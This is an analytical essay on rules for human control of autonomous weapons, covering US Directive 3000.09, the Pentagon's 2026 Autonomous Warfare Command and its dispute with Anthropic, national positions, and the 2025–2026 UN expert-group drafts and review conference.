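The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon's design must leave its commanders and operators able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Judgment is a weaker requirement than control, since a commander who decides carefully when and where to launch a munition has used judgment even if nobody can affect the munition afterwards. The word "appropriate" also sets no minimum, and the United States has told the UN talks that the appropriate level can differ between weapons and situations.

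The directive's more specific design rules require weapons to complete their attacks within a timeframe consistent with what the commander and operator intended (Congressional Research Service, 2022). A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or seek further input from its operator. The 2023 version applies the same requirement to the area of the attack. The radar munition that destroys itself after two hours could satisfy the rule without any link to a person.

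According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the directive classes "fire and forget" weapons, such as certain guided missiles, as semi-autonomous because they engage only targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. They are therefore exempt from the special review that most autonomous weapons need. In that review, three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a weapon before formal development begins and again before forces use it. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases are also exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

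The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons, so the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE agents, which are supposed to work with minimal human oversight, need no approval under it. Maven seems to fall outside the directive too, because it recommends targets but does not attack them.

The directive matches the 2021 principle most closely on risk assessment. It requires realistic testing, aims to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, and requires senior officials to sign off. It sets no clear minimum level of human control. The 2023 version applies the Pentagon's ethical principles to AI in weapons, but these include the "governable" principle, which Taddeo and colleagues had criticised for setting no minimum.

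### American policy in 2026

In July 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to the directive's definitions because people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" means. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) had reported in June that Trump had directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

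On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' drone programmes under one headquarters. According to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon wants to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October. The new command needs legislation, but the memo says Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

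The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", with no mention of human judgment. This is weak evidence that the rules have changed, since a mission statement need not repeat every policy. The greater risk is that, in practice, a reviewer with a deadline has less time to find a software error that thousands of cheap drones may share. If officials also start using the urgent-need waiver routinely, the directive will lose its strongest safeguard even if its text stays the same.

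The Pentagon also disagreed with a supplier, Anthropic, over who may set limits on military use of its AI. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to give way in February 2026, Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

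Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a human, but did not rule out such weapons permanently. His argument rests on risk, so a better model could overturn it. The Pentagon replied that the law already limits what it may do, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. It has a point about leaving such limits to a company, since voters cannot remove a company's executives and a competitor can always offer looser terms. Still, Anthropic's limit was stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which permits fully autonomous weapons once senior officials have approved them.

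### Russia, China and the NATO states

Russia also endorses human control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in ensuring that autonomous weapons comply with the law. But he wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Under this standard, no other government could show that Russia had too little control. The Molniya without an antenna would meet the standard if Russia said that programming its destination was sufficient control.

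China said less, and its position is compatible with almost any outcome. It welcomed the experts' work, supported developing rules within the UN's convention on conventional weapons, and asked for a next step that everyone could accept. Under China's 2018 definition, which covers only weapons that nobody can switch off, such rules would regulate very little.

NATO's own text is closer to the 2021 principle than either. The "governability" principle in the alliance's October 2021 AI strategy calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like the work of Taddeo and colleagues, it covers defence AI in general. However, it is a political commitment and doesn't specify how quickly anyone must be able to act.

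NATO's members disagree on binding rules. Belgium wants a treaty. France said in September that the next round of talks could be a negotiation, but that it would work for a mandate everyone could accept. Britain, which already makes its project teams assess risk under JSP 936, stressed the need for broad support. The United States asked for several more years of expert work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Türkiye opposes any step towards a binding instrument.

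### The UN draft of December 2025

The parties to the convention gave the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) three years, from 2024 to 2026, to agree on elements of an "instrument", without settling whether it would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft. The 18 December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to comply with international law, and then lists bans and measures that partly define the phrase.

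One ban covers any use in which the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. Whether a use is banned therefore depends on the place as well as the weapon. A commander could anticipate what the radar munition would do over a fenced test range, but not over a village that refugees might reach. The clause does not specify how exact the prediction must be. It concerns what the commander can predict before the attack, and does not require anyone to check afterwards whether the prediction still holds.

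Under the draft, states should also restrict what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. These limits are sensible and much like the ICRC's, but the draft gives no figures, so a limit on duration could be six minutes or nine hours. The user chooses the limit, even though one that is safe over the sea could be far too long over a town.

Another measure would stop a weapon from significantly modifying its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during use. This protects the original risk assessment, which would no longer apply if a munition approved for attacking radars learned to attack radio masts. The word "significantly" is open to interpretation. A weapon that extends its search area by 5 per cent to follow a moving target has changed its mission only a little, but the added area may contain a village.

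Under the clause closest to the 2021 floor, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" makes either one sufficient, so a state could comply fully and still launch a munition that has a self-destruct timer but that nobody can deactivate after launch.

A last measure would confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and restrict them to "military objects". Taken literally, that term excludes soldiers, so the weapons could not be used to attack them. Few governments can have meant that, and nine months later campaigners were still asking for a ban on weapons that target people.

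Elsewhere the draft calls for legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and steps to prevent automation bias. Together these cover much of what a supervisor needs to understand the weapon. But no clause provides for anyone to watch it after launch, and the control measures are only things states "should" do, while the bans are unqualified. The radar munition would satisfy nearly every measure, since it has a set target type, time limit and boundary, makes a single attack, and carries a self-destruct device. Only the requirement to anticipate its effects would protect the families in the village.

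### What states cut in September 2026

In den Bosch issued a new draft on 5 June 2026, put it into a draft report on 7 July and suggested further changes on 11 August, according to the transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group began its last session on 31 August and adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, after removing much of what had distinguished the draft from existing law. The table draws on the December text and, for the later versions, on accounts by Human Rights Watch and in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21.

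| Provision | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes | Yes | No |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No | Yes | No |
| Limit on the number of attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| No major change to the mission without a human | Yes | Yes | No |
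| Review of modified weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law | Yes | Yes | No |

The draft text referred to ethics until the final week of the talks. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the campaigner Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep the paragraph containing that reference. Predictability and reliability were in the text for a much shorter time. The December draft uses neither word, though it includes the similar idea of anticipating effects. The June draft required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what a weapon does. The United Nations transcript shows that Armenia was still welcoming the safeguards on reliability on 3 September, so states removed the word within the last two days.

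Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham answered with definitions. Traceability, for example, meant recording and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye added that nobody can expect absolute predictability of a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Pakistan had the stronger argument, since engineers routinely require a bridge to be reliable without requiring that it never fail. States also had three months after the June draft to agree on what the disputed terms meant.

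The draft clause banning unpredictable effects provoked a more serious dispute. 한겨레21 reports that Israel argued the law requires attackers to make a reasonable assessment from the information they have, and does not make an attack unlawful because they failed to foresee a weapon's effects. That is a fair account of how the law judges commanders, but the clause required only the foresight that the law of war already requires. The United States called it redundant, since another clause required any use to be lawful. Austria replied that the clause had been in the draft for a long time and that no delegation had objected before. If the United States was right, removing the clause changed nobody's obligations, but critics lost a sentence they could have quoted against a particular launch.

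In den Bosch dropped the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He told delegates that some could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. The clause on changes to the mission lasted longer. On 4 September, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood that clause a few hours before the group adopted a report without it.

The phrase about control also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Portugal and Pakistan resisted because "human" no longer modifies "control" in the new order, so a machine's control of itself could count. Pakistan had earlier proposed that judgement means deciding matters such as whether a target is lawful and whether the civilian harm would be excessive, and that control means being able to carry out that decision, including by stopping an attack in progress.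 Adopting Pakistan's definition would have brought the group very close to the 2021 floor.

### Which weapons the report covers

The adopted report does contain an agreed description of the weapons, which governments had failed to reach for a decade. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes it in full. The weapon must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operating it, in a way that results in loss of life. Because the test is capability, a Kargu-2 still seems to count when its operator has turned off its autonomous functions, so investigators don't have to find out which mode it was in.

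According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, In den Bosch also put on record an understanding that the description distinguishes a specific group of targets chosen by the attackers, such as a particular formation of vehicles, from a category within which the weapon finds its own targets. The description therefore covers a munition that searches for any radar of a certain type, but probably not a missile fired at one chosen tank, much as in the American directive.

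Sari thinks the description leaves important questions open because it covers weapons and components "operating together". In a modern network, the sensor that finds a target, the computer that checks it and the launcher that fires may change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say in advance which equipment makes up the weapon, or which of it needs a legal review. In an earlier paper, Sari argued that people and machines both help select targets even when the weapon is autonomous, because people narrow the range of possible targets before the machine picks one. He would rather define these weapons by how the operator and the machine divide the work. That would suit the 2021 principle better, since it directs attention to what the operator can still do.

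### Türkiye's reading

A few hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that, in its interpretation, the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany had taken a similar view in 2025, and Italy spoke of control that people exercise directly or indirectly.

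The reading is sound but incomplete, and it could be consistent with the 2021 principle. A supervisor who watches a ship's gun and can switch it off does not steer each shot. But a weapon can be free of constant direct control either because a supervisor is letting it work or because nobody is supervising it. Türkiye's wording covers both cases, and the adopted report does not clearly separate them.

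The following verdicts compare the main standards with the three demands of the 2021 principle.

| Standard | An informed person who can stop the system | Risk assessment | Fire-and-forget use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Encouraged, with no fixed minimum | Strong for most autonomous weapons, but officials can waive the senior review | Allowed for homing missiles, and for searching munitions after review |
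| Russia's position | Each state decides | Each state decides | Each state decides |
| NATO's governability principle | Yes in substance, but with no time limit | Implied by the duty to detect unintended consequences | Hard to reconcile with the principle |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Training and testing required of users, but a timer can replace the off switch | Legal review and realistic tests | Allowed within limits |
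| UN report, September 2026 | Weaker, since "control" need not be human | Weaker, without the review of modified weapons | Allowed within fewer limits |

Some version of the deactivation clause probably survived, since neither Human Rights Watch nor the Korean account lists it among the cuts. The report also kept a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects it will have. None of the three standards written for weapons includes an assessment of the risk to international stability, and none covers the software that recommended targets in Iran.

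### The November 2026 conference

The report went to a review conference of the convention's 128 parties, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Support for negotiations was broad. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that 130 states had at some time backed a binding instrument. It also found that 76 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of the parties. In 2025, 156 states had also voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution asking the group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

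Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a treaty and wanted to conclude it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which cites the Guardian's coverage. A less ambitious proposal, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, had a clear majority early in the week. But the convention works by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposal that most states support.

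Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the final night of the talks. Delegates tried a "framework protocol", then a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation was said to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. By half past three both terms had been removed. The United States, which preferred voluntary norms, had also worked to weaken the text, but Russia was the state that held out at the end.

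The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, the expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028, draft a text, and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States have committed to very little beyond that work. They have not promised to ban or restrict anything, and no government has to change how it controls a weapon in the meantime. Any state can block the text, its legal form or both.

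Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". That is defensible if the alternative was no mandate, since the group can now draft a whole instrument rather than only elements of one. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Its disappointment seems better justified, because the disagreement that stopped the conference will remain in 2028, and the United States and Russia have given no sign of changing their minds.

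### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty do not claim that autonomous weapons are above the law. They reason as follows.

1. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, whatever its technology.
2. An autonomous attack that breaks these rules is already unlawful.
3. Autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so reduce civilian deaths.
4. New restrictions would stop some of these improvements, and the states most likely to misuse the weapons would not join.
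5. Governments should therefore explain and apply the law they have.

Retired US Air Force general David Deptula defends the fourth step in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He considers most proposed restrictions well intentioned but often ill informed, and expects them to weaken national security and endanger more lives. India also worries that rules that stigmatise the technology will hold back legitimate research.

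Existing law is enough to condemn the worst cases, such as a drone that Russia aims at a gas station full of civilians or a weapon setting that kills surrendering soldiers. It deals badly with the radar munition, because the duty to cancel an attack applies only once a problem "becomes apparent". If nobody can see the village, that duty never takes effect. Attackers must also take constant care to spare civilians, and a lawyer could argue that this forbids them to give up the means of noticing such problems, but several governments plainly do not read the law that way.

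Existing law also differs between states. Neither Türkiye nor the United States is a party to the 1977 protocol that sets out many of these rules in detail, including the duty to review new weapons. Türkiye said in September that words such as "must" in the report bind each state only to the extent of its own obligations. Austria warned that without common rules, states will interpret the law in many different ways. This risk is a stronger reason for a treaty than the claim that the law does not cover machines, because it exists even if every government acts in good faith.

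A treaty has its own limits. The convention lets each party choose which protocols to accept, so Russia could have allowed the negotiations and then declined to join. A protocol based on the December draft would have left the main gap open, since a timer would still have counted as enough control. And a state that expects its rival to cheat gains little from a promise nobody can inspect. The case for a treaty therefore depends on its text. A clause requiring that a person be able to notice a change in circumstances and stop the weapon, wherever the weapon runs long enough for the change to matter, would add more to existing law than several pages restating it.

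Supporters may now seek that clause in another forum. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for this move, citing the states that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 after talks under the convention produced only restrictions. South Africa and South Korea had warned in September against splitting the talks, because the convention includes the major military powers and a rival process probably would not. The mine ban is also an awkward model because five European countries close to Russia have recently left it. A treaty among willing states would mostly bind governments that already accept human control, but Russia could not veto its wording, so it could require an off switch as well as a timer.
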